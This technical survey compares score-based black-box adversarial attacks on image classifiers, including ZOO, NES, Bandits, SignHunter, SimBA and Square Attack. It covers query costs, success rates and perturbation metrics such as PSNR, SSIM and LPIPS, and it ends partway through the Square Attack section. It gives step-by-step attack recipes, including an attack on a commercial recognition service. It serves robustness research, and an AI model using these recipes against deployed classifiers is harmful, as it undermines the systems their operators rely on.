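# Query count, success rate and visual quality in score-based black-box attacks on image classifiers

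## Score-only attacks and the three quantities they are judged on

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as tabby cat or fire engine. Around 2014 researchers showed that changing the pixels in a way a person would hardly notice can make such a network misclassify a picture it had classified correctly. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, the difference between it and the original is the perturbation, and a procedure for finding adversarial examples is an attack.

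In a score-based black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the classifier's internals. They submit an image, read the score for each class, alter the image slightly and submit it again. Each submission, together with the scores it returns, is one query. The attack succeeds when the top class is wrong but the image still looks much like the original.

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, name three dimensions on which to judge a score-only attack: how often it succeeds, how many queries it takes and how large a perturbation it leaves. These trade off against each other. An attacker who may alter the image heavily needs few queries and rarely fails, but keeping the change small leaves less room to search, so the attack takes more queries or fails on some images. Most papers in this field report a gain on one of the three, which needs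 to be weighed against losses on the other two.

### What the attacker can see

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities that add up to one by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. "Score" refers to either logits or probabilities. Softmax keeps the order, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, but it compresses differences. When a classifier is almost certain, small changes in the image still change the logits but barely move the top probability from a value such as 0.9999.

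An attacker with score access can submit any image and read these numbers, up to a query budget, the maximum number of queries allowed per image before the attack counts as failed. An attacker who can also see the weights (white-box access) can compute the gradient, the direction in pixel space that changes the scores fastest, exactly and in one step. An attacker who sees only the top label learns nothing from a query unless that label changes, so label-only attacks need many more queries. *Random Logit Scaling*, a 2026 paper on defences, reports dozens of queries per image for the strongest score-based attacks and thousands for label-only attacks.

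Queries cost money and take time, and a long run of near-identical images may attract attention. When Guo and colleagues attacked Google's commercial image-recognition service in 2019, it charged $1.50 per thousand queries. Some rival attacks would have needed up to 100,000 queries per image, or $150 at that price.

Researchers run these attacks mainly to measure robustness, meaning how well a classifier's answers hold up under deliberate attack. A white-box attack is the stronger test when the tester has the weights and the gradients are reliable. Often the tester doesn't have the weights. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that many deployed models can only be queried through a remote interface. Gradients can also mislead, because some defences scramble them without making the classifier much harder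 to fool. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) note in *Dashed Line Defense* that many of these defences were later broken by attacks designed with the defence in mind. Score-only attacks don't need access to the classifier's gradients, so they offer a check on the apparent robustness of such defences.

Most tests use one of two image datasets, ImageNet or CIFAR-10. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and more than a million photographs, which are usually scaled to 224 by 224 pixels in attack papers. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and 60,000 images, each 32 by 32 pixels.

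### The margin loss and the loop

To steer the search, the attacker needs a single number for how close the current image is to success. The usual choice is the margin loss. Write s_j(x) for the score of class j on image x, and y for the true class. For an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, the margin loss is

margin(x) = s_y(x) − max s_j(x), over all j ≠ y.

Suppose a classifier scores a picture of a cat 0.70 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog", with every other label lower, so the margin is 0.50. After some changes to the picture, the scores are 0.45 and 0.40 and the margin is 0.05. The top label is still "cat", so an attacker who sees only the label would notice no progress. If further changes bring "cat" to 0.41 and "dog" to 0.44, the margin is −0.03 and the attack has succeeded.

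A targeted attack must produce one chosen class t, and its margin swaps the roles:

margin(x) = max s_j(x) − s_t(x), over all j ≠ t.

The targeted loss also turns negative on success, but it usually starts further from zero. With 1,000 classes, a randomly chosen target often starts with a score near zero, and the attacker has to raise it above all the others. Guo and colleagues, who chose their targets at random, allowed 10,000 iterations for untargeted attacks and 30,000 for targeted ones. They also used a simpler loss, the probability of the true class (or, for targeted attacks, the negative of the target's probability). This loss can guide the attack, but it omits the strongest rival class, whose score determines when the label changes.

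Nearly every score-based attack then runs some version of the same loop, which Fu and colleagues write out in general form:

1. Start from the original image and read its scores.
2. Propose a changed image that stays within the permitted distance of the original.
3. Query it and compute its margin.
4. Keep the new image if its margin is lower than the best so far; otherwise keep the old one.
5. Stop with a success when the margin is negative, or with a failure when the query budget runs out.

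*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, builds its score-based attacks from much the same blocks. The attacks differ mostly in step 2. Random search draws a change from some distribution and relies on step 4 to separate good draws from bad. Gradient estimation makes several queries before it updates the image. Javeri and colleagues give the standard recipe: push the image a tiny distance μ along a random direction u, divide the change in the loss by μ, multiply the result by u, and average over m such directions. The attacker then moves the image in the direction opposite to that average and, if this takes it outside the permitted region, returns it to the region's edge.

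The number of queries per iteration therefore varies between attacks. A random-search step may use one query, while a gradient estimate from m directions uses at least m. Two attacks that both converge in 100 iterations can differ fiftyfold in the number of queries they use.

The loop also depends on the returned scores reflecting the classifier's real margin. One defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), changes the scores without altering the top label, so that the margin the attacker observes often rises when the real margin falls. Against the ordinary loop, the classifier behind AAA kept 61.7% accuracy. Fu and colleagues then let the attacker switch between accepting lower margins and accepting higher ones whenever progress stalled, and accuracy under the same defence fell to 41.5%. A low success rate therefore applies only to the search procedure tested, and a better procedure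 may do more harm to the same classifier.

### Success under two budgets

Two limits bind the loop: the query budget B and the perturbation bound ε (epsilon), the largest perturbation allowed in a stated norm. Guo and colleagues write the attacker's problem with both, as minimising the loss subject to a small enough perturbation and at most B queries. Let q_i(ε) be the number of queries that an attack needs to fool the classifier on image i when the bound is ε, and let it be infinite if the attack never gets there. Over N images, the attack success rate is

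S(B, ε) = (number of images with q_i(ε) ≤ B) / N.

The N images should all be ones that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. An image it already misclassifies needs no attack, and counting it as a success would inflate the success rate. Guo and colleagues drew 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images for this reason.

S cannot fall as B grows if the attack runs the same way at every budget, but this is not guaranteed for attacks that plan their step sizes around the budget. S normally rises with ε as well, since every image inside a small bound is also inside a larger one. It rose steeply in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, who varied the largest change allowed to any pixel value. At 1/255, a single step on the usual 256-level scale, the best score-based attack reached a success rate of 0.31. At 32/255, the worst reached 0.79 and all the others 1.00. A success rate therefore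 means very little without its ε, and the attacks that reached 1.00 can be told apart only by their query counts.

A paper can fix any two of the three quantities and report the third. The most common design fixes the perturbation bound and the query budget and reports the success rate, usually with a query count, though not all papers average that count in the same way. A paper could also fix the bound and a required success rate and report how many queries the attack needs, or fix the number of queries and the success rate and report how small the perturbation can be.

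Fixing only one quantity is more informative, because the other two can then be plotted against each other. Zheng and colleagues fix ε and plot success against the number of queries. For label-only attacks, they fix success at 100% and plot perturbation size against queries, which suits these attacks because they start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and work back towards the original. *STROKE* (2026), which presents an attack that covers small parts of the image, fixes the altered area at a nominal 1% or 2% and plots success against the query budget. Guo and colleagues plot both success and average perturbation against queries, so that a reader can see whether the attack that needs fewer queries also perturbs the image more.

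An evaluation can also start from a fixed query budget. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) runs its attacks at 360 or 720 queries per image and reports several measures of image quality. Such measures need to be reported with a success rate, because an attack that stops early on difficult images, before distorting them badly, will appear to cause little damage on average.

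Fixing the bound also makes the perturbations from many attacks nearly the same size. An attacker who may change every value by up to 8/255 gains nothing by changing it less, so these attacks are designed to use the whole allowance. Any difference in how their perturbations look has to come from the pattern.

### Measuring the damage

The simplest measures use only the perturbation, which is the altered image minus the original, value by value. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so the perturbation has 150,528 values. *Foolbox* (2017), a software toolbox for robustness tests, divides pixel values by their permitted range, so they run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255. Papers use both scales, so the same bound can appear as 8, 8/255 or 0.031. Three norms are in general use for measuring the size of the perturbation.

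- The L0 norm counts the entries that changed at all. Attack papers usually count pixels, while the formula in *Foolbox* counts values, and the two can differ by a factor of three.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, the ordinary Euclidean length.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute difference anywhere in the image.

Changing all 150,528 values by 0.05 gives an L2 norm of √(150,528 × 0.05²) = √376.32, or about 19.4. Changing 376 values by the full range, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, gives about the same norm. The first change looks like a faint haze over the whole picture, while the second produces about 125 glaringly coloured pixels.

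The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the L2 norm in other units. First take the mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of values. Then, with R for the range of the pixel values,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(R² / MSE),

in decibels, where higher means closer to the original. If every value changes by 8/255, the MSE is (8/255)² ≈ 0.00098 and the PSNR is about 30 dB. The table puts the three changes side by side.

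| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | Values changed (L0) | L2 | L-infinity | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 0.05 | 150,528 | 19.4 | 0.05 | 26.0 dB |
| 376 values by 1 | 376 | 19.4 | 1 | 26.0 dB |
| Every value by 8/255 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.031 | 30.1 dB |

The last row also gives a lower limit on PSNR. No perturbation within an L-infinity bound of 8/255 can score below 30.1 dB, however ugly its pattern, so reporting a PSNR of 31 under this bound adds almost no information. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which built attacks for all three norms, warned that no distance perfectly measures similarity as humans perceive it.

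The other common measures look at the pictures themselves. The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*. It slides a small window over both images, 11 by 11 pixels with more weight at the centre, and compares three things inside it: average brightness, contrast, and structure, meaning whether light and dark fall in the same places. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance in the original window, μ′ and σ′² those in the altered one, and κ the covariance between the two. Then

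SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁)(2κ + C₂) / ((μ² + μ′² + C₁)(σ² + σ′² + C₂)).

The constants, C₁ = 0.01² and C₂ = 0.03² for pixel values between 0 and 1, keep the fraction stable where the image is very dark or has very little contrast. The image's overall score is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1, and the score can fall below zero when an alteration reverses light and dark.

Two changes to an image can have the same PSNR but very different SSIM. Raising every pixel in a flat grey area from 0.5 to 0.55 affects only SSIM's brightness term, and SSIM stays at about 0.995. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 0.05 gives the same PSNR and the same value for every norm, but it adds texture, and SSIM drops to roughly 0.26. Wang and colleagues made the same point by distorting a photograph of a boat in five ways, each adjusted to an MSE of about 210 on the 0-to-255 scale. SSIM ranged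 from 0.99 for a uniform shift in brightness down to 0.69 for heavy JPEG compression.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduces LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares the activations two images produce at several layers of a trained neural network. At each position, LPIPS scales each image's list of activations to unit length, multiplies each channel by a weight and takes the squared distance between the two lists. It averages these distances over positions and adds up the layers. Identical images get 0, and lower values mean the images are closer. To set the weights, Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64 by 64 pixel patch with two distorted versions and asked which was nearer to the original. They did this for three networks (AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet), and LPIPS values from different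 networks are not comparable.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is a different kind of measure, because it compares two sets of images. It comes from work on image generators, where no original exists to compare with: *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it to test how closely generated pictures as a group resemble real ones. The method passes every image through Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and takes the activations near its end. It then computes their mean m and covariance matrix C for each set and measures the gap between the two bell-shaped distributions with those means and covariances:

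FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower means the sets look more alike. Shuffling the altered images, so that each one stands opposite the wrong original, leaves the FID exactly as it was. It can register that an attack leaves a common stain on a whole batch, but it cannot say how far any one picture has moved. Sample size matters as well. The 2017 paper used 50,000 generated images for each estimate, whereas attack papers that test on ImageNet typically use about a thousand.

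Some recent papers add no-reference measures such as NIQE and BRISQUE, which score an image without comparing it to an original. These measures become necessary when an attack generates a new image instead of editing an existing one. One of the methods compared in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* synthesises its image from the class name. PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS would then compare two different images of, say, a dam, and a poor score would not show that the image was damaged.

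## ZOO, NES and Bandits: paying queries to estimate a gradient

An attacker who sees only a classifier's scores can estimate the gradient from queries and use the estimate in an ordinary white-box attack. Between 2017 and 2019, the number of queries needed for an untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier fell from hundreds of thousands per image to about a thousand or fewer. Better gradient estimates account for part of the drop, but the later attacks were also allowed to change the image far more, and their results tables do not show how much that helped.

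### ZOO: one value at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, start from the definition of a derivative. (The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values and never its derivatives.) To learn how the loss f responds to the i-th value of the image, the attacker raises that value by a tiny amount h, queries, lowers it by h and queries again:

ĝ_i = (f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)) / 2h,

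where e_i is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere. Inception-v3, the network behind nearly all the results below, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, which have 268,203 values. At two queries per value, one gradient costs 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

ZOO avoids making that many queries by never computing a whole gradient. Each iteration picks 128 values at random, uses 256 queries to estimate their derivatives, and updates only those values. The attack also reduces the search space by representing the perturbation as a 32 by 32 pixel image, or 3,072 values, and enlarging it to full size by interpolation, so 6,144 queries cover every derivative once. For some images, no perturbation this coarse produces an adversarial example. The attack then moves on to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128 pixels, and samples more often from regions where the perturbation is already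 large, which tend to lie around the main object.

ZOO has no perturbation bound. It minimises

‖x − x₀‖² + c·f(x),

the squared L2 size of the perturbation plus a constant times the loss. The loss is a margin computed on the logarithms of the probabilities, which undoes much of softmax's compression, and it stops at zero. Once the classifier gets the image wrong, only the size term remains to reduce, and the attack spends its remaining queries on making the perturbation smaller.

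ZOO's untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, with a mean L2 norm of 1.199. The white-box attack on which ZOO is modelled succeeded on 100%, with a mean norm of 0.373. Chen and colleagues give no mean query count, but their limit of 1,500 iterations amounts to 384,000 queries. They also tried to make the network classify a photograph of a bagel as a grand piano. The network initially gave "bagel" 97.0% confidence and "grand piano" 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. They ran this test on a single image, chosen because the untargeted attack had failed on it.

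### NES: random directions in pairs

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the values at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), replaces the loss at x by its average over random noise around x, because the gradient of that average is easy to sample. The attacker draws m images of Gaussian noise, u₁ to u_m, and queries each one twice, once added to the image and once subtracted:

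ĝ = (1 / 2mσ) · Σ [f(x + σu_i) − f(x − σu_i)] · u_i.

Apart from the pairing, this is the standard random-direction method. The pairing cancels whatever the two sides have in common, including the loss at x, which would otherwise obscure the small differences between them. The attack used σ = 0.001 and 25 pairs, so each estimate took 50 queries.

The image then moves by

x ← clip(x − η·sign(ĝ)).

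The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, so every value moves by the same amount, η = 0.01. Clipping projects the result back into the permitted range. An attacker under an L-infinity bound gains nothing by leaving part of the allowance unused, so only the signs matter as long as the loss is roughly linear.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the targeted NES attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with random target classes, ε = 0.05 and a cap of one million queries. It succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps. They estimated that it used two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation methods. They declined to compare NES with ZOO directly because ZOO uses the L2 norm and runs for a fixed number of iterations.

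ZO-signSGD, a general optimisation method from 2019, is nearly the same procedure as the NES attack. It estimates a gradient from random directions and steps along the gradient's signs, and *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2020) describes the NES attack as its projected version. The signed step reduces image quality. *ZO-AdaMM* (2019) found that both methods finished with either a high attack loss or a large distortion, and noted that ZO-signSGD converges only to the neighbourhood of a solution. In the primer's comparison, which covered only five images, the method that usually succeeded first did not find the smallest perturbation.

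Attacks still use random directions. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) applies them to software that reads text from images, because a full-resolution page has too many values to probe one by one.

### What 100 directions recover

Let g be the true gradient in d dimensions, and let u₁ to u_q be random directions of unit length, all at right angles to one another. With a small enough probe, each direction reveals ⟨g, u_i⟩, the component of g along u_i. The estimate adds these components up:

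ĝ = Σ ⟨g, u_i⟩ · u_i.

This is the projection of g onto the space that the q directions span, so ⟨ĝ, g⟩ = ‖ĝ‖² = Σ ⟨g, u_i⟩². The squared cosine of the angle between estimate and truth is then

cos² = ⟨ĝ, g⟩² / (‖ĝ‖²·‖g‖²) = Σ ⟨g, u_i⟩² / ‖g‖².

If q = d, the directions form a complete basis and the sum is exactly 1. Since the directions are random, each of the d terms has the same expected value, 1/d. With q directions, the expected squared cosine is therefore q/d.

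For q = 100 and d = 268,203, the squared cosine is 0.00037. The typical cosine is the square root of this, about 0.019, which corresponds to an angle of 88.9 degrees, so the estimate is almost perpendicular to the gradient. A cosine of 0.5 would take about 67,000 directions. The directions in NES are independent and so not exactly perpendicular, but this barely changes the cosine. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019), which biases the estimate with a substitute model, approximates the cosine for independent directions as √(q/(d + q − 1)), which also gives 0.019. Pairing the queries has a larger effect, since 100 queries then cover only 50 directions and the cosine drops to 0.014.

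Such an estimate can still lower the loss. Javeri and colleagues use a standard inequality for zeroth-order methods, which in simplified form is

f(x − ηĝ) ≤ f(x) − η⟨g, ĝ⟩ + (L/2)·η²·‖ĝ‖²,

where L limits how fast the gradient can change from place to place. Write s for the length of the step and c for the cosine. The loss then changes by at most −s·c·‖g‖ + L·s²/2, which is negative for every step shorter than 2c‖g‖/L. The best step guarantees a decrease of c²‖g‖²/2L. Since c² averages q/d, the guaranteed decrease grows in proportion to q, and an attacker gets about as much per direction from many rough steps as from a few careful ones.

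The perturbation bound also allows a much larger change than the white-box attack needed. Changing all 268,203 values by 0.05 gives an L2 norm of 25.9, about 70 times the white-box average of 0.373. If the loss were linear, a direction whose cosine with the gradient is 1/70, or 0.014, would be enough to fool the classifier. The loss is linear only over short distances, so the attacker takes many small steps with fresh directions. The random errors partly cancel while the component along the gradient accumulates. A median NES run probes 5,775 directions, and if the gradient stayed the same throughout, their combined estimate would have a cosine of about 0.15 with it.

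*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) tested how well an attack works with a poor gradient estimate. The experiment kept a random 20% of the true gradient's signs, set the rest at random and moved each image one step of 0.05. More than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images were misclassified. Keeping 20% of the signs gives a cosine of about 0.2 with the full set, ten times what 100 directions provide, so the experiment is better evidence for a long run of poor estimates than for any single one.

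### Bandits: using what the attacker already knows

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues also prove that NES comes close to least squares, the best estimator for an attacker with no advance knowledge of the gradient. Their explicit bound is too loose to establish much for ImageNet-sized images, but the geometry also suggests that a better estimator would help little, because 100 measurements give no information about the part of the gradient outside the span of the directions probed. Any further saving in queries requires some knowledge of the gradient before querying.

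The Bandits paper reports two regularities in the gradient. The gradient changes slowly during an NES attack, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between successive steps, yet NES estimates each one from scratch. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so averaging the gradient over small square tiles leaves its direction much the same.

Their attack takes its name from bandit optimisation, in which a player learns only the outcome of the move actually made. It keeps a running guess v at the gradient and repeats four steps:

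1. Draw a random direction u and form two variants of the guess, v + δu and v − δu.
2. Query the image nudged along each variant.
3. Shift v towards the variant that raised the classifier's loss more.
4. Move the image along v, and carry v over to the next round.

The attack therefore updates the image after every two queries, whereas NES used 100 per update in the same L-infinity experiments. To exploit the similarity between neighbouring pixels' gradients, v holds one value per colour for each tile of 6 by 6 pixels. This cuts d from 268,203 to about 7,500, so by the q/d rule each direction recovers about 36 times as much of the squared cosine, minus whatever is lost by averaging within tiles.

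Both ideas reduced failures. In untargeted attacks with ε = 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries, NES failed on 22.2% of images. Reusing the last gradient cut this to 11.6%, and adding tiles cut it to 4.6%. Reuse alone also saved queries, averaging 1,214 on the images that NES could also fool, while NES averaged 1,735 over its successes. The average for reuse over all its successes was higher, at 1,781, because they included harder images.

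On VGG16, an older network, Bandits failed more often than NES under an L2 bound (17.2% of images versus 11.6%), though it used about half as many queries when it succeeded. In this test, both attacks used settings tuned for Inception-v3.

### SignHunter: only the signs, from coarse to fine

If the step uses only the signs of the gradient, estimating the magnitudes as well may waste queries. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduces SignHunter, which searches for the signs directly. It starts with an arbitrary sign for every value in the image and changes each value by the full ε in that direction. It flips all the signs and queries again, then does the same for each half, each quarter, each eighth and so on down to single values. It keeps a flip if the loss is at least as high as the best so far and otherwise reverses it.

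In each query, the values with the largest gradients have the most influence on the sign chosen for their block. If all the gradient's entries have equal magnitude, and the initial guess is right throughout the first half and wrong throughout the second, three queries recover every sign, while flipping n values one at a time would take n + 1. A complete run takes about 2n queries, as many as ZOO uses to estimate the full gradient. The attack is then at least as effective as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a white-box attack that takes one step of ε along the true signs, provided the loss is close to linear over that distance.

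In practice the attack ends long before that. SignHunter averaged 579 queries on ImageNet, at which point it has only begun on blocks of roughly 500 values. It also gains from probing at full perturbation size, because every query is itself a candidate adversarial example, whereas the NES probes, at σ = 0.001, only measure the slope.

The table gives the main ImageNet results, all on Inception-v3. Query counts are means over successful attacks unless marked.

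| Attack | Reported by | Goal | Perturbation | Query cap | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Chen and colleagues | Untargeted | No bound; mean L2 1.199 | 384,000 | 88.9% | Not given |
| NES | Ilyas and colleagues, NES paper | Targeted | L-infinity 0.05 | 1,000,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
| NES | Ilyas and colleagues, *Prior Convictions* | Untargeted | L-infinity 0.05 | 10,000 | 77.8% | 1,735 |
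| Bandits | Ilyas and colleagues, *Prior Convictions* | Untargeted | L-infinity 0.05 | 10,000 | 95.4% | 1,117 |
| NES | Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly | Untargeted | L-infinity 0.05 | 10,000 | 74% | 1,536 |
| ZO-signSGD | Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly | Untargeted | L-infinity 0.05 | 10,000 | 77% | 1,055 |
| Bandits | Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly | Untargeted | L-infinity 0.05 | 10,000 | 93% | 1,010 |
| SignHunter | Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly | Untargeted | L-infinity 0.05 | 10,000 | 98% | 579 |

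SignHunter's lead depends on the norm. Under an L2 bound of 5, it failed on 23% of images, compared with 11% for Bandits. SignHunter changes every value by the same amount, so this bound limits each change to about 0.0097, while other attacks can make larger changes to the values that matter most.

The results reported for competing attacks also depend on who ran them. NES under the L2 bound failed on 34.4% of images with a mean of 2,938 queries in *Prior Convictions*, and on 42% with a mean of 1,394 in the SignHunter paper. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tuned the other attacks on an artificial loss function, and Bandits then failed on 95% of CIFAR-10 images under the L-infinity bound, which suggests poor settings more than a weak attack. ZO-signSGD failed on 23% of images in their test, but on only 2.2% to 10.6% across the three ImageNet networks in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks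 and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022). These discrepancies are a good reason to compare attacks in a common codebase, such as the one in which Zheng and colleagues implemented 29 query-based attacks.

Later researchers have kept the estimators but changed what they search over. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, for example, runs both ZO-signSGD and SignHunter inside an image generator.

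### Visual quality becomes a setting

ZOO fixes the number of iterations and measures the perturbation. NES and later papers fix a bound on the perturbation and measure queries, so the researcher decides in advance how much the image may change. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found no standard practice for choosing the bound. They took their ImageNet bounds from *Prior Convictions*, which made their results comparable with that paper's.

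At ε = 0.05, SignHunter's perturbation has an L2 norm of up to 25.9, more than 20 times ZOO's average of 1.199. NES and Bandits may distort images as much, but their papers do not report the distortion. Some of the reduction in queries since ZOO therefore came from allowing more distortion, but the published figures do not show how much. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2019) offers a fairer comparison. It replaced ZOO's coordinate-wise estimates with random directions and searched a smaller space, which cut mean query counts by at least 93%, whether counted up to the first success or up to the same level of distortion. Most of ZOO's queries were thus avoidable without making the image worse. *AutoZOOM* also uses extra queries to improve image quality, estimating the gradient from one random direction per step until the attack succeeds and from several per step afterward.

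The perturbations from NES, Bandits and SignHunter also differ in pattern, even though all three satisfy the same bound. NES builds its perturbation from independent noise in every pixel, Bandits from tiles of 6 by 6 pixels, and SignHunter from long runs of values that change together. SSIM depends heavily on the pattern, so a ranking by SSIM or LPIPS could differ considerably from the ranking by queries. None of the three papers reports either measure.

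## SimBA and Square Attack: random search with small steps or full-size changes

SimBA (Guo and colleagues, 2019) and Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) do not estimate a gradient. Both propose a random change to the image, query the result and keep the change if the score improves. Applying a change therefore takes no queries beyond the one that tested it. Javeri and colleagues cite both attacks as examples of hill climbing.

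SimBA starts from the original image and adds small steps until the label changes. Square Attack changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount before its first query, then rearranges the pattern without making the changes smaller. On ResNet-50, a network that many attack papers use, SimBA averaged 1,665 queries and Square Attack 73. But SimBA's perturbations had an average L2 norm of 3.98, while the version of Square Attack that averaged 73 queries allows an L2 norm of up to 19.4.

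### SimBA: small steps that cannot cancel

SimBA (short for Simple Black-box Attack) needs a step size a and a set of directions. The directions are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. The whole attack fits in fewer than 20 lines of code:

1. Query the original image and record the probability of the true class.
2. Pick a random direction q that the attack has not used yet.
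3. Add a·q to the image and query it. If the true class's probability has fallen, keep the change.
4. If it has not fallen, subtract a·q instead and query again. Keep this change if the probability falls.
5. If neither sign helps, discard q.
6. Return to step 2 until another class comes top or the budget runs out.

Testing a direction takes one query if the first sign works and two if it does not. Guo and colleagues measured an average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per direction.

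Since the directions are at right angles and none comes up twice, no step can undo or reinforce an earlier one. This fixes the size of the perturbation in advance. After T accepted steps it equals

δ = a·(±q₁ ± q₂ ± … ± q_T).

Multiplying out ‖δ‖² gives one term for every pair of directions. The terms that pair two different directions are zero, because the directions are at right angles. Each of the T terms that pair a direction with itself contributes a². Hence

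‖δ‖² = T·a², and ‖δ‖ = a·√T.

Clipping pixels to their valid range can only shorten the perturbation, so a·√T is an upper limit on its L2 norm. With a = 0.2 and T = 400, that limit is 0.2 × 20 = 4.0, almost exactly the average that Guo and colleagues report. They set no separate perturbation bound in their untargeted tests, but their limit of 10,000 iterations caps the norm at 0.2 × √10,000 = 20.

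An attacker can trade queries against image quality by changing the step size a. Halving a allows four times as many accepted steps at the same L2 norm. Guo and colleagues also found that the true class's probability falls almost linearly with step size along a random direction. If each accepted step lowers that probability by s·a on average, lowering it by D takes D/(s·a) steps and leaves a perturbation with an L2 norm of √(a·D/s). On this estimate, halving the step size requires about twice as many queries and makes the final perturbation about 29% smaller.

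### Single pixels or cosine waves

The simplest set of directions is the pixel basis, in which each direction is one colour value of one pixel. A step of 0.2 changes that value by 51 on the 0 to 255 scale. After 400 steps, the attack has changed at most 400 of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image (0.27%), and the changes appear as small, sharp, scattered specks.

The alternative, SimBA-DCT, uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each direction is a wave across the whole image, so a step of 0.2 in one 224 by 224 colour channel changes a typical pixel by 0.2/224, or about 0.0009, which is less than a quarter of one level. Guo and colleagues start with the lowest eighth of the frequencies, which are the broadest waves, and add another thirty-second whenever the attack has tried them all.

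Broad cosine waves are better search directions than single pixels. On ResNet-50, a step one way or the other lowered the true class's probability for 98% of randomly chosen cosine directions, compared with 73% of pixel directions, and the probability fell more steeply along the cosine directions. The table gives the results for 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images.

| Goal | Directions | Success | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean L2 |
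|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Pixels | 98.6% | 1,665 | 944 | 3.98 |
| Untargeted | Cosine waves | 97.8% | 1,283 | 582 | 3.06 |
| Targeted | Pixels | 100% | 7,899 | 7,038 | 9.53 |
| Targeted | Cosine waves | 96.5% | 8,824 | 4,854 | 7.04 |

In the untargeted attack, using cosine waves takes fewer queries and leaves a smaller perturbation, but fails slightly more often. Some images seem to have no adversarial example within the low frequencies, and a few targeted runs had not succeeded after 60,000 queries. Slow runs like these explain why the targeted cosine attack has the lower median query count but the higher mean. Guo and colleagues suggest choosing the frequency range for each image, but leave that to later work.

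The advantage of low frequencies disappears on small images. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, both versions succeeded every time, but the cosine version averaged more queries than the pixel version (353 versus 322) and produced a slightly larger perturbation. A 32 by 32 image has far fewer directions to choose from, so searching only a fraction of them helps less.

The number of queries needed also depends on the classifier. DenseNet-121, another ImageNet network, misclassified almost every image after 6,000 queries when the attack changed pixels, or 4,000 when it added cosine waves. Inception-v3 still classified some images correctly after 10,000 queries.

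Guo and colleagues also attacked Google's image-recognition service, which returns a list of labels with probabilities. They counted an attack as successful when it removed the original top three labels from the list. SimBA succeeded on about 70% of 50 images within 5,000 calls per image, which would cost $7.50 at Google's price. A label-only attack reached 25% with the same number of calls.

To compare query counts and perturbation sizes fairly with other attacks, Guo and colleagues kept their own success rates near 100%. SimBA needed fewer queries and smaller perturbations than Bandits, which in their test averaged 5,251 queries and an L2 norm of 5.00 and succeeded on only 80.5% of images. They ran Bandits with its default settings, and a later comparison was much less favourable to SimBA.

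### Square Attack: the whole allowance at once

Square Attack in its L-infinity version never makes a small change. It runs as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each colour channel, choose +ε or −ε at random and shift the pixels by that amount. Query the result.
2. Place a square at a random position.
3. For each colour channel, choose +ε or −ε at random and set the perturbation to that value throughout the square.
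4. Query the new image and keep the square if the margin loss has fallen.
5. Repeat from step 2, shrinking the squares on a fixed schedule, until the margin is negative or the budget runs out.

In step 3 the attack adds +2ε or −2ε and clips the result to the permitted range. A step of 2ε is just large enough to move a value from one edge of the bound to the other, so each square replaces the pattern beneath it with one solid tint. There are eight possible tints, because each of the three channels has two options.

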